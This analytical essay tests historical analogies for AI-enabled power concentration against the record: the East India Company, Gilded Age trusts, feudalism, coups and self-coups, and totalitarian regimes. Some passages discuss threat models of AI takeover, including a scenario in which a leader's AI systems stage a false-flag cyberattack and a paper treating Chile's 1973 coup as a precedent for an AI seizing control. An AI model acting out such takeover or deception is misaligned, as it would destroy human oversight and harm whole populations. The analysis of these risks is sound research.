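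This right let the Company finance its wars from land taxes, so shareholders no longer had to. The taxes paid Indian soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought in more taxes. The taxpayers had no vote in the Company or in Parliament. Clive saw this at once, and wrote in 1765 that "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact". Four years later he told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 soldiers and an income of five to six million pounds a year.

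The conquest also led the directors to defend their authority as "rights" of their own, instead of "privileges" that the Crown had lent them. Srivastava counted how often the directors discussed their sovereign rights from 1750 to 1775, using the records of all 16,740 directors' and shareholders' meetings between 1678 and 1795. The discussions increased around peace agreements and after the *diwani*, and peaked in 1773, when Parliament was trying to regulate the Company.

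### How the state recovered control

Parliament first responded by taking a share. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and the government dropped its claim to Bengal's revenues. Within a few years wars, corruption and a famine in Bengal had left the Company unable to pay, and it asked for a bailout. Parliament lent the money and in 1773 imposed a governor-general and closer oversight. But the prime minister, Lord North, avoided the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the monopoly alone, because it was the main way of bringing India's wealth to Britain.

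An act of 1784 went further, setting up six commissioners to supervise the directors and forbidding wars of conquest. Distance still limited what anyone in London could do, because a letter and its reply took ten months. In 1782 Parliament had told the directors to remove the governor-general, Warren Hastings, for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October, when Hastings was gaining ground in a war. The politician Edmund Burke later had Hastings impeached, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

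The Company stopped trading in 1833 and continued only as a government. After the Indian uprising of 1857, the British state took over its territories and army, and dissolved the Company in 1874.

Historians give several reasons for this ending. According to the Independent Institute's summary, Phillips and Sharman stress the growing cost of the company-states' power and a change in ideas about who should hold it. Stern's later work, reviewed in Raianu's *Philip Stern, Empire, Incorporated* (2025), describes a centralising state replacing a world of shared and overlapping sovereignty. Srivastava thinks the Company's claim to rule in its own right helped to provoke the reaction. Each of these accounts involves more than the state noticing an abuse and correcting it.

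How long the British state took to recover control depends on the date chosen. It gained legal supervision of the Company in 1784, 19 years after the *diwani*, but took over the government of India only in 1858, after 93 years. The later date better reflects practical control, since the Company kept conquering territory after 1784 despite the ban. But ministers supervised it throughout those conquests and approved of many of them, so it is hard to say how much of the Company's behaviour after 1784 was the state's own policy.

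### Two essays from the summer of 2026

William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books about the Company, applied its history to technology firms in a *New York Times* essay of late August 2026, which DT Next reprinted. He argues that these firms are acquiring the attributes of states, and that their money can damage politics at home as well as abroad. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, had earlier made a similar comparison in a Bloomberg column, which The Star ran as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). He wrote it after a Group of Seven summit where executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with national leaders as guests, and he warned that "the invitation could one day run the other way".

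Several of the figures in the two essays disagree:

| Claim | Dalrymple | Mukunda | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the Company's army | About 200,000 by 1803 | About 260,000, undated | Clive claimed 50,000 in 1769; official returns give about 155,000 in 1805 and well over 200,000 by 1857 |
| Comparison with the British Army | Roughly twice as large | About twice as large | Srivastava says only that it was larger than England's by 1800 |
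| Members of Parliament with a financial stake | About 40% held stock around 1772 | Nearly a quarter held stock or drew Company pay in the 1770s | Former Company servants held about 45 seats, or 8%, by 1790 |
| Time under Company rule | Conquest from 1756 to 1803 | Ruled much of India for a century | A century is right for Bengal, but too long for most of India |

The army grew for most of its history, so the first disagreement is partly due to different dates. *A Licence to Print Money* (2019), a review of Dalrymple's own 2019 book in the Dublin Review of Books, gives another figure, 250,000 in the early nineteenth century. The larger numbers probably belong to decades after 1803. Neither argument depends on which figure is right, because even 50,000 men were enough to hold Bengal.

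Both percentages for Parliament are for the same decade, so dates can't explain the disagreement. Mukunda's is lower than Dalrymple's even though his category is broader, since it includes people on the Company's payroll. Neither says whose count he uses. Dalrymple also writes that around one in 20 members of Parliament sat on the Company's board. That would be about 28 of the 558 members of the Commons, but the board had only 24 seats. The figure can only be right if it covers everyone who served over some longer period.

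The share of legislators with a stake in the East India Company matters more than the size of its army, because it partly explains why Parliament was slow to regulate the company. But owning stock didn't make members obedient. Parliament passed the acts of 1773 and 1784 over the directors' objections, and the members who had made fortunes in India never acted as a bloc.

Dalrymple's modern comparisons need care too. He notes that investors value the chip maker Nvidia at over $5 trillion, roughly Germany's GDP. But a company's market value is what investors would pay for all its future profits, while GDP is one year's output. His figure for the Company is more useful because it compares two yearly spending totals. By the end of the eighteenth century, the Company's yearly spending in Britain equalled about a quarter of the government's. The American federal government spends about $7 trillion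 a year, so an equivalent company would have to spend about $1.75 trillion, more than two and a half times Walmart's revenue.

Mukunda's main example of domestic political power is a 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in New York. He says AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race, which was won by a candidate who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda calls the result a draw, because every politician now knows what the industry will spend against its enemies. That may be true, but he would presumably also have counted an industry victory as evidence of power. To find out whether the money frightened legislators, someone would have to check how they voted afterwards.

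### One company, several lessons

Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations", and Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* presents this as the main lesson of his essay. He also cites China, where Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in 2020. Within days, the authorities stopped the flotation of his company Ant Group, which was worth over $310 billion. Mukunda stresses that Britain broke the East India Company's power only after Indians had lived under it for a century. Dalrymple agrees about the delay and warns that the chance to undo such power "closes fast".

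These two lessons are compatible. The case suggests that a company can't become permanently immune to its own government, or at least that this one couldn't, but it gives little reason to expect a government to act before the company does enormous harm. For Indians, the change in 1858 replaced a foreign company with a foreign state, which governed them for another 89 years. Dalrymple acknowledges that the economic exploitation continued.

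The technology writer Daniel Jeffries draws a different lesson in a post that *A 21st Century East India Company* reproduces. He attacks a paper on American leadership in AI, which he reads as recommending that a handful of companies, working with the security services, control the most advanced systems. He thinks the privilege itself is the danger. He expects licences and export controls to create "American AI aristocracies", while rivals such as China build their own chips.

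Jeffries is right that the East India Company began with a grant from the state and fought hard to keep other English merchants out. His worry also resembles the risk that Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought call exclusive access. But the Company's right to raise an army and collect taxes explains its conquests in India better than its trading monopoly does. The Company went on governing for 25 years after it had stopped trading altogether, and competition with an armed French rival helped draw it into Indian wars. Opening AI to more companies would reduce the advantage of any one of them, but the Indian case gives no assurance that several powerful firms would be safer than one.

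Other writers treat the Company as a model of partnership between state and business. The Economist has used it to discuss state-owned firms, including the benefits of tying a company's interests to a nation's. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes technology companies as carving the world into digital colonies for the United States and China. On this account, the firms serve their governments and endanger everyone else.

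People who apply this precedent to current events can disagree even about the same event. In October 2026 Ukraine's drones suddenly lost much of their use of Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Indian politician Manish Tewari, in *Will Tech Oligarchies Be The Death Of The Nation-state?*, calls this an act of sovereign consequence by a private company. Reed and Sage-Passant (2026), in *Merchants of Power*, report that the loss came after Ukraine refused a White House demand to stop bombing Russian refineries, and that Musk said the American government set the terms of use. They conclude that the state eventually reasserts control over the merchant. Musk had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but the timing fits his account.

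### Private armies, in 2019 and 2026

In *The Anarchy*, his 2019 book on the East India Company, Dalrymple noted an important difference between the Company and modern firms: "neither Facebook nor Shell possesses regiments of infantry". In 2026 he called this remark "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age". The book's comparison with modern firms takes up only a few pages, as History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study* noted.

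Some newer evidence supports him. In 2022 Musk declined to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea, which reportedly foiled a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Palantir, a data analysis company, holds a $1.3 billion contract for the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, and the Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit.

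Most of this shows companies supplying the state, which arms manufacturers already did in 2019. A commission in the reserves puts an executive under military command and gives him no soldiers of his own. The Crimean decision is much better evidence, because one owner's judgement affected a battle. But a company that can switch off someone else's communications has the power to obstruct, whereas the East India Company's soldiers could occupy a province and collect its taxes. Dalrymple still accepts that technology firms have no standing armies, so he has widened the comparison from armies to military capabilities.

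The disanalogy of 2019 would disappear if a company had weapons that only it controlled. Mukunda suggests in passing that AI companies might not need a quarter of a million men, given how drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine. But no AI company has weapons under its sole control today.

Dalrymple's best counterexample is Anthropic. The Pentagon ordered the company to let its models be used for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic has sued, and the courts haven't settled the matter. As Dalrymple says, Parliament had intervened to restrain a company's violence, while the Trump administration was trying to remove restraints that a company had placed on itself.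 So a state's power over a company is reassuring only if something else restrains the state.

### What carries over to AI companies

The East India Company's rise depended on a weak state in India and a distant one in Britain. An AI company operates within easy reach of its own government's courts and police, and the US government can cancel a contract in a day. Officials might still struggle to supervise it if its systems worked too fast or were too hard to understand, but somebody would have to show that this had the same effect as physical distance. AI companies also have no equivalent of Bengal, which gave the Company income that customers, investors and voters at home could not withhold.

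The analogy works better for countries that depend on foreign firms. Freedman (2026), in *Sovereignty for sale*, observes that the American government can force SpaceX to comply in an extreme case, while other governments that rely on it can't. Their one recourse is to find a substitute. Reed and Sage-Passant describe how rulers humiliated by the Hanseatic League, a medieval association of trading towns, built up their own industries and opened other routes. They see the same reaction in Europe's plans for its own satellites.

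The Company's hold on British politics also has a modern counterpart. The biggest technology firms employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress, by Dalrymple's figures, and a collapse in their share prices would hurt millions of savers. Government ownership could strengthen their hold on politics. Fortune (2026) reported in July that President Trump was considering a government stake in AI companies, and that populists on the left and right had praised the idea. A stake would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps some control. But after 1767 the British government had a financial interest in the company it was supposed to discipline, and it rescued the company in 1773.

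### Railways and Standard Oil

The Gilded Age, when American industry grew rapidly after the Civil War, is a closer match in one respect, because its powerful companies operated in their own country. In *AI’s railroad to corruption* (November 2026), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, against 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890. The railway figure is actual spending, while much of the AI figure is a forecast.

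Zuckerman argues that railways needed so much capital that only a few people could build them. Industrialists then formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices, and bribed politicians to leave the trusts alone. He thinks the same could happen with AI, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The first step also applies to AI, but high costs don't guarantee a monopoly. A railway had power over a farming town because the town had one line, and nobody could move the track. A business that rents an AI model can often switch to another company's within weeks. Railway investors also built far too much. In the depression of the 1890s about a quarter of the country's track belonged to bankrupt companies, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger groups. An AI crash could likewise ruin some of today's owners and leave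 ownership more concentrated.

A better parallel may be control over the things other firms depend on. Secret discounts from railways helped Standard Oil undercut other refiners, and by 1880 it had about 90% of American refining. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages in data, talent and routes to customers as well as in computing, and AI developers often need one of them as a partner. A cloud company that favoured its own partner would resemble those railways.

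Talking Points Memo emphasises personal control instead. On this view, Mark Zuckerberg can direct Meta as Carnegie and Vanderbilt directed their businesses, and such men now intervene openly in politics, which nobody at the top of the economy had done for a century. Zuckerberg's special voting shares support the comparison, but it is weaker for Amazon, whose founder owns only about a tenth of the shares.

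The break-up of Standard Oil is a more hopeful precedent than the end of the East India Company. Congress passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890. Ohio's supreme court ordered the Standard Oil trust to dissolve in 1892, but its owners regrouped under the laws of New Jersey. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court broke the company into 34 parts. The break-up did not require a war. Rockefeller had great influence and became even richer afterward, but he had no soldiers, and he relied on the same courts to protect his property.

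The law professor Zephyr Teachout proposed a similar remedy in The Nation (2025), arguing that the three big cloud companies should have to divest. An AI company would be easier to divide than an oil company in one way, since each successor could have a full copy of the model. Time is the main difficulty. Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, so the court broke up a monopoly that competitors had begun to erode. If an AI company's lead were growing quickly, a five-year lawsuit might end too late to matter.

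Zuckerman also writes that reforms such as the secret ballot came only decades later, but most American states adopted the secret ballot between 1888 and 1892. The political system was therefore beginning to reform while the trusts were still growing. This was possible because the industrialists had corrupted elections but could not abolish them.

### The new feudalism

Joel Kotkin, a conservative writer on cities, goes further than Zuckerman. In *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, October 2026), he claims that the leading technology companies are more powerful than any state except China. He compares their owners to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta at Runnymede in 1215. According to Marriott (2025), Kotkin's earlier book argues that medieval lords had power because they controlled the land that serfs worked, and that technology owners control the "digital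 territory" on which modern workers depend.

People with very different politics use the feudal analogy. *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who called technology firms feudal lords in 2013, and Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing former finance minister of Greece. In *Critique of Neofeudal Reason*, Morozov identifies Kotkin as the idea's most vocal supporter on the right. Morozov once accepted the idea but now rejects it. Agreement between left and right makes the analogy less likely to be just a partisan insult, but both sides may simply dislike the same companies.

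Dependence carries over from feudalism. A shopkeeper who sells through one website, or a programmer who can't work without one company's AI, has to accept the owner's terms, and the owner can exclude either of them without a trial. But a lord could legally stop a serf from leaving and send armed men to bring him back. A technology company can make leaving difficult, and only the state can use force to hold anyone.

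Feudalism is also an odd precedent for concentrated power, because it divided authority among many lords, each with his own soldiers and courts. That division allowed the barons at Runnymede to restrain their king. Someone who feared a president with an AI-controlled army might want similarly independent centers of power. Kotkin intends Runnymede as a warning about overly powerful subjects, but most people remember it as an early limit on arbitrary rule.

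His claim that the companies outrank governments is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic and Jack Ma, or with his own reporting. He notes that employees at large technology firms give overwhelmingly to Democrats, and quotes a former head of a San Francisco business association who says that chief executives go along with this because they "fear their employees". Medieval lords needed their serfs too, since land was worth little without people to work it. An owner whose AI systems did most of the work would not need programmers, and feudalism offers no example of a lord who could do without serfs.

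## Coups and elected governments that removed checks on themselves

Companies have rarely overthrown the governments of their own countries. Army officers and heads of government have seized power far more often, and historians have recorded in detail who helped them and who refused.

### How a few soldiers can win

Coup plotters rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014), a book based largely on Ghana's many coups, that they can succeed anyway because most officers want to avoid shooting their comrades and to end up on the winning side. Each officer therefore does what he expects the others to do.

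A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose an officer prefers the present government. He puts a value of 10 on supporting it if it survives, 6 on supporting the plotters if they win, and 0 on being on the losing side. If p is the probability that the plotters win, he does better by joining them when

6p > 10(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 62.5%. So an officer who dislikes the plot will join it once he is fairly confident that it will succeed. If everyone expects the government to survive, everyone obeys it, including the people who hate it.

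Plotters therefore try to change expectations. Davidson described Singh's account to Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. They occupy a few important buildings to make this believable, and everyone else's silence seems to confirm it. Some call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. An officer who disagrees has no safe way to find out how many others do.

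This explains how ten soldiers took over Ghana in 1981. But the method works only on people who care what the rest of the army will do. Forethought's report on coups lists Gabon as another success for a tiny force, saying that 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in 1963. The coup actually happened in February 1964, and French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days.

### Leaders who already hold office

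Soldiers and officials already take orders from a leader who attempts a self-coup, so he doesn't have to convince anyone that he is in charge. He has to get them to keep obeying after he breaks the law. Many will do so out of habit or because the order looks lawful, an advantage that a rebellious colonel lacks. But he usually has to act against a parliament or a court whose members have legal authority of their own.

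Elected leaders can avoid that confrontation by moving slowly. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this "executive aggrandizement" and argues that it has become more prominent as open coups and self-coups have declined. A leader might first add seats to the courts or retire judges early so that his later laws survive. He can weaken the press by refusing licences or giving state advertising only to friendly owners. He can then change the electoral rules, or the body that supervises elections, long before polling day. Each step has majority support and usually some respectable justification, so his opponents struggle to persuade people that this is the moment to resist.

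Davidson uses "executive coup" and "self-coup" interchangeably for the point at which a leader removes the last check on their power. Bermeo's distinction between sudden and gradual removal of checks is more useful for comparing cases, because different people have to refuse to cooperate to stop each kind.

### Seven cases

The seven cases below include governments of the left and the right, sudden and gradual changes, and successes and failures. They can show whose cooperation mattered, but because they were chosen for variety, they can't show how often such events happen or succeed.

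| Case | Who had to cooperate | Who refused | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | President Hindenburg, conservatives, Catholic parties | Social Democrats and communists | Other parties' votes for the Enabling Act |
| Chile, 1973 | Commanders of the army, navy, air force and police | The head of the army, until he resigned | The four forces acted together |
| Peru, 1992 | The army | Most of Congress and a few generals | Army support, with public approval |
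| Venezuela, from 1999 | Judges, election officials, the army | Some officers, oil workers and, later, most voters | Loyal courts and a loyal army |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Two-thirds of parliament, judges, media owners | Most voters in 2026 | An election the government could lose |
| Spain, 1981 | Regional army commanders | The king and nearly all the commanders | The king's denial that he backed the plot |
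| South Korea, 2024 | Soldiers and police at parliament | Legislators and some commanders | A quick vote in parliament |

Hitler became chancellor legally in January 1933, and an emergency decree after the Reichstag fire let the police arrest his opponents. The Enabling Act, which allowed his cabinet to make laws without parliament, still needed two-thirds of the votes. The Nazis and their nationalist allies had 340 of the 538 deputies who voted, and needed 359. They got 444, because the Catholic Centre Party and several smaller parties joined them while stormtroopers stood in the hall. The police had kept the communist deputies away, but 444 votes would have been enough even if all 647 elected members had voted. In that case, the act would have failed without the Centre Party's 72 votes. Hitler might have ignored a defeat, but he would have had to break the law openly, and the army hadn't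 yet sworn loyalty to him.

Chile had two coup attempts in 1973. In June a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and General Carlos Prats, the head of the army, put the revolt down within hours. Prats resigned in August after losing the support of his generals. On 11 September the army, navy, air force and national police acted together against the government, and President Salvador Allende died in the palace. The country's crisis had worsened by then, but the biggest difference between the two attempts was how the commanders behaved.

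The failed 1981 coup in Spain fits Singh's theory best. On 23 February, Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero took the lower house of parliament hostage, and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. The plotters told other commanders that King Juan Carlos was behind them. The king denied this in a series of telephone calls and then, shortly after one in the morning, appeared on television in uniform to deny it publicly. Tejero surrendered the next day. Many commanders obeyed the king out of personal loyalty. Forethought worries about loyalty to one person, but in this case it protected democracy because the king refused to join the plot.

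In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end it, including 18 from Yoon's own party. A special forces commander later testified that he hadn't passed on an order to drag the lawmakers out. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

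In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the courts, with the army behind him and polls showing that most Peruvians approved. Members of Congress swore in his vice-president as a rival president, but the army ignored them. Foreign pressure made Fujimori hold elections for a new congress that year, and he ruled until a bribery scandal brought him down in 2000. President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve an unpopular Congress in December 2022, but the army and police refused to help, and he lost office the same day. Neither president had the legal authority for what he did, so the law can't explain why only Fujimori succeeded.

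In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez obtained a new constitution in 1999, enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004, and took the main opposition television channel off the public airwaves in 2007. Officers and voters resisted at several points. Officers removed Chávez for two days in April 2002, but other soldiers brought him back as crowds demanded his return. Voters gave the opposition control of parliament in 2015 and, according to the opposition's copies of the tally sheets, defeated Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, by a wide margin in 2024. By then loyal judges and election officials could overturn a defeat, and the army accepted their decisions.

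### Hungary and Venezuela in late 2026

Davidson called Venezuela the best example of the whole process and suggested that Hungary might be the best recent one. The situation in both countries has changed since then.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. It forced hundreds of judges into retirement. Friendly businessmen bought news outlets until the party controlled about 80% of the media market's resources, according to Reporters Without Borders figures cited in Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie*. After 2022, Orbán often governed by decree.

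Viktor Orbán still lost the election on 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) points out that Fidesz won 68% of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. Fidesz had written electoral rules that gave the winner extra seats, and in 2026 those rules gave Tisza enough seats to change the constitution.

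Magyar has used that power quickly. In June parliament set a retroactive eight-year limit on serving as prime minister, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. A constitutional amendment in July removed President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee. Sulyok signed it, saying neither he nor the Constitutional Court had the power to block it, according to LB.ua's *Президент Угорщини підписав зміни до конституції які позбавляють його посади* (2026). The same amendment restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which was expected to remove four of the fifteen, including the court's president, according to Lidovky.cz's *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec prezidenta*. Orbán accused the new government of autocracy.

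In Venezuela, American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, but his government stayed in power. The supreme court told his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). By 3 December she had promised elections but had not set a date, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). Washington wants Venezuela to renew the court and the electoral authority first. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, starting a six-month period for calling a vote. The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned in October and wants an election in 2027, but Rodríguez's talks with the opposition exclude her. According to a New Yorker profile of Rodríguez, quoted in The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026), "everyone knows" the Americans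 in Caracas are running the country.

Forethought's report names three relatively mature democracies that slid backwards: Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, and Hungarian voters did so in 2026. It took foreign soldiers to remove Venezuela's president, and they left most of his government in office. These cases support the report's claim that backsliding happens, but they are much weaker evidence that it leads to lock-in. However, *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* warns that an election alone cannot repair the compromised courts and media that remain after Orbán's defeat.

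### Which steps AI would change

Forethought's report identifies human obstacles in past coups and examines which of them AI would remove. In one of its invented scenarios, a head of state gains sole access to the most advanced AI. His party wins landslides with precisely targeted messages, while he spies on his opponents and takes them to court. His AI systems then carry out a cyberattack that appears to come from a foreign power. He uses the attack as a pretext to invoke emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

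Of the seven cases, Germany in 1933 most resembles the scenario, but it differs in two important ways. The Nazis won only 44% of the vote in March, even with opponents in jail, so they needed other parties. Most historians also think a lone Dutch communist set the Reichstag fire, so Hitler exploited an emergency that he hadn't created. A leader with the AI in the scenario could create the emergency and might not need allies. The German case therefore can't show that creating an emergency or acting without allies would work.

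AI would probably have mattered most in Spain and South Korea, where the result depended on what armed people did within a few hours. In South Korea, soldiers hesitated outside the National Assembly chamber, but machines built to obey Yoon would have gone in. In Spain, a good imitation of the king's voice might have won over a few regional commanders before he could telephone them, although they could have called the palace to check.

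AI would have made less difference to how Fidesz rewrote Hungary's laws. According to the report, AI is likely to help leaders find legal loopholes and dismantle checks, but Fidesz already had enough lawyers to produce a new constitution within about a year of taking office. It needed a two-thirds majority, which AI could help a party win, but probably only if the party had exclusive access to the best systems.

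After a strike, Chávez dismissed some 18,000 workers from Venezuela's state oil company in 2003. This gave him firmer control of the revenue, but production never returned to its earlier level, partly because so many skilled people had gone. A government that could replace such workers with AI would lose much less production after a purge.

### Chile as a precedent for AI takeover

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a historical precedent for each of six dangers. The precedent for a sudden takeover by an AI system is the Chilean coup of September 1973. Chin uses it to show how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful entity with different aims, in a way that is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin acknowledges that people carried out the coup, but suggests that an AI might organise something similar remotely.

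The paper explains how it selected the six risks but gives no rule for selecting the precedents. Chile is an obvious choice for someone who starts from the takeover scenario and looks for a match. The coup was sudden and famous, and it replaced what Chin counts as 46 years of democratic rule with 17 years of dictatorship. Someone who started from a list of coup attempts would also have found Spain's and the one Prats defeated in Chile ten weeks earlier.

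Chile's coup is a weaker match for an AI takeover than it first appears. Chin says that a takeover would be harder to prevent if it gave few signs, as with a covert conspiracy, but Chile had plenty of warning. Tanks had attacked the palace in June, and in August the lower house passed a resolution accusing the government of breaking the constitution and calling on the military ministers to act. Chile's armed forces also had the country's heavy weapons from the start, while a new AI system would be more like Cortés in having to acquire weapons or persuade people who had them.

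The dictatorship also ended because its leaders failed to coordinate. When Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, the head of the air force admitted the defeat to reporters that night, and the other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. Chile's coup shows that a long-standing democracy can fall in a day, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could bring one down or that nobody could undo the result.

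### American presidents

Davidson told Filan that many commentators think democratic backsliding is happening in the United States. Analogies to a government still in office are especially easy to distort, because nobody knows how the episode will end.

Critics of the second Trump administration cite its first months as an example. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate federal departments, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice, helped to dismantle the foreign aid agency USAID, which Congress had established in law. DOGE staff gained access to payment and personnel systems and used AI to pick out contracts to cancel. These critics argue that a few people with technical access bypassed the civil service within weeks, and that better AI would let such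 a group both disrupt and run the departments.

Defenders reply that the constitution gives executive power to the president, that voters had just chosen him, and that officials he can't dismiss answer to nobody. They can also point out that Musk left DOGE after about four months and quarrelled publicly with Trump, and that in November 2025 the government's personnel director said DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body. Because Musk's power had depended on the president's support, DOGE is a better precedent for a president using AI against his own officials than for a technology executive taking over.

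Critics on the right often cite Franklin Roosevelt. In 1933 he dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, and the Supreme Court later ruled unanimously against him. In 1937 he proposed adding up to six justices to the court, which had struck down several of his laws. He broke the tradition of serving only two terms, and in 1942 he signed the order under which the army confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. His defenders answer that Congress passed his programme and voters re-elected him three times. The Senate stopped his plan for the court in 1937, even though Democrats held over three-quarters of the seats. Conservatives also cite more recent examples, such as Joe Biden's attempt to cancel about $400 billion of student debt, which the Supreme Court blocked in 2023.

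Each side can tell a frightening story about AI from half of these facts and leave out the rest. American reactions to Hungary are similarly divided. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Magyar has no mandate to weaken barriers that helped defend Hungary's sovereignty against Brussels. *Hungary After Orbán*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes his government as attempting a democratic renewal that carries risks. Either could be right, but a reader could have guessed each position from the name of the organisation.

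A politically neutral criterion has to describe acts without naming parties or aims, and whoever uses it has to apply it to governments they like. Four questions would cover most of the cases here:

1. Did the government remove or bypass someone whose job included refusing it?
2. Did it follow procedures that already existed, and obey when a court ruled against it?
3. Do its changes limit its own side as much as its opponents?
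4. Can the opposition still win an election and take office?

Roosevelt and Trump both did what the first question describes. On the second question, Roosevelt accepted the court's rulings against him. In 2025, several federal judges found that Trump administration officials had failed to comply with their orders, and the administration disputed those findings. The answer to the fourth question differs between Venezuela in 2024 and Hungary in 2026, although both governments had spent years weakening the courts and the press.

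Magyar's government does badly on the first question, since it removed a president and several judges before their terms ended. Human Rights Watch, which had also criticised Orbán, said the changes recalled the Fidesz era, according to ProTV.md's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. But András Baka, whose own term as president of Hungary's Supreme Court was cut short by Orbán's government, considers Magyar's approach justified if it leads to a new constitutional order. His argument is a serious objection to any purely formal test, because restoring a captured court may require some of the acts used to capture it.

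The third question partly meets his objection. Tisza's twelve-year limit on serving in parliament applies to every party, but for now it mainly hurts Fidesz, because Tisza had no members in the previous parliament. Magyar also says he wants a constitution that a two-thirds majority can't keep rewriting, which would restrict his own party. According to Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026), the governing party will name only ten of the 40 members of the council advising on the text, but the government will write the draft.

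## Ideologies and totalitarian states

Orbán and Chávez weakened courts and broadcasters but left most of private life alone. Totalitarian governments tried to control private life too, and people who write about AI use them as precedents for two fears. One is that a few people could gain complete and permanent control over everyone else. The other is that one set of values could spread everywhere and become impossible to change.

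Rulers and values can each last without the other. North Korea is a precedent for lasting rulers, since the Kim family has held power since 1948 even though official doctrine has moved away from Marxism and the state removed the word "communism" from its constitution in 2009. Confucianism is a precedent for lasting values, since its teaching in China outlasted one ruling family after another, including Mongol and Manchu conquerors.

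### What totalitarian regimes controlled

Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), distinguished totalitarian regimes from ordinary tyrannies. A tyrant wants obedience and can ease repression once his opponents are gone. Stalin's terror grew after he had crushed his opponents, and Arendt concluded that its purpose was to make people incapable of acting on their own. She counted only two regimes as fully totalitarian, Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union from 1930.

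The economist Bryan Caplan takes a similar view in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thinks these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn people into willing servants. He borrows a list of their methods from the historian Richard Pipes: an ideology covering all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Control of the economy funded the party's plans and made every citizen depend on the state for a living.

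A small group that took power with AI could do without much of this. If machines did the work and the fighting, the group would have little reason to care what anyone else believed. Totalitarian states are therefore a doubtful guide to what such rule would look like, though they may still show how long tight control can last.

### How they ended or softened

The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. He considers three causes: defeat in war, leadership succession, and comparison with freer countries.

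| Regime | War | Succession | Contact with freer countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–45 | Total defeat | Not tested before the defeat | Little effect | Ended after 12 years |
| Soviet Union, 1917–91 | Survived a German invasion | Stalin's heirs ended mass killing; Gorbachev liberalised | Officials lost faith in the system | Softened after 1953, ended in 1991 |
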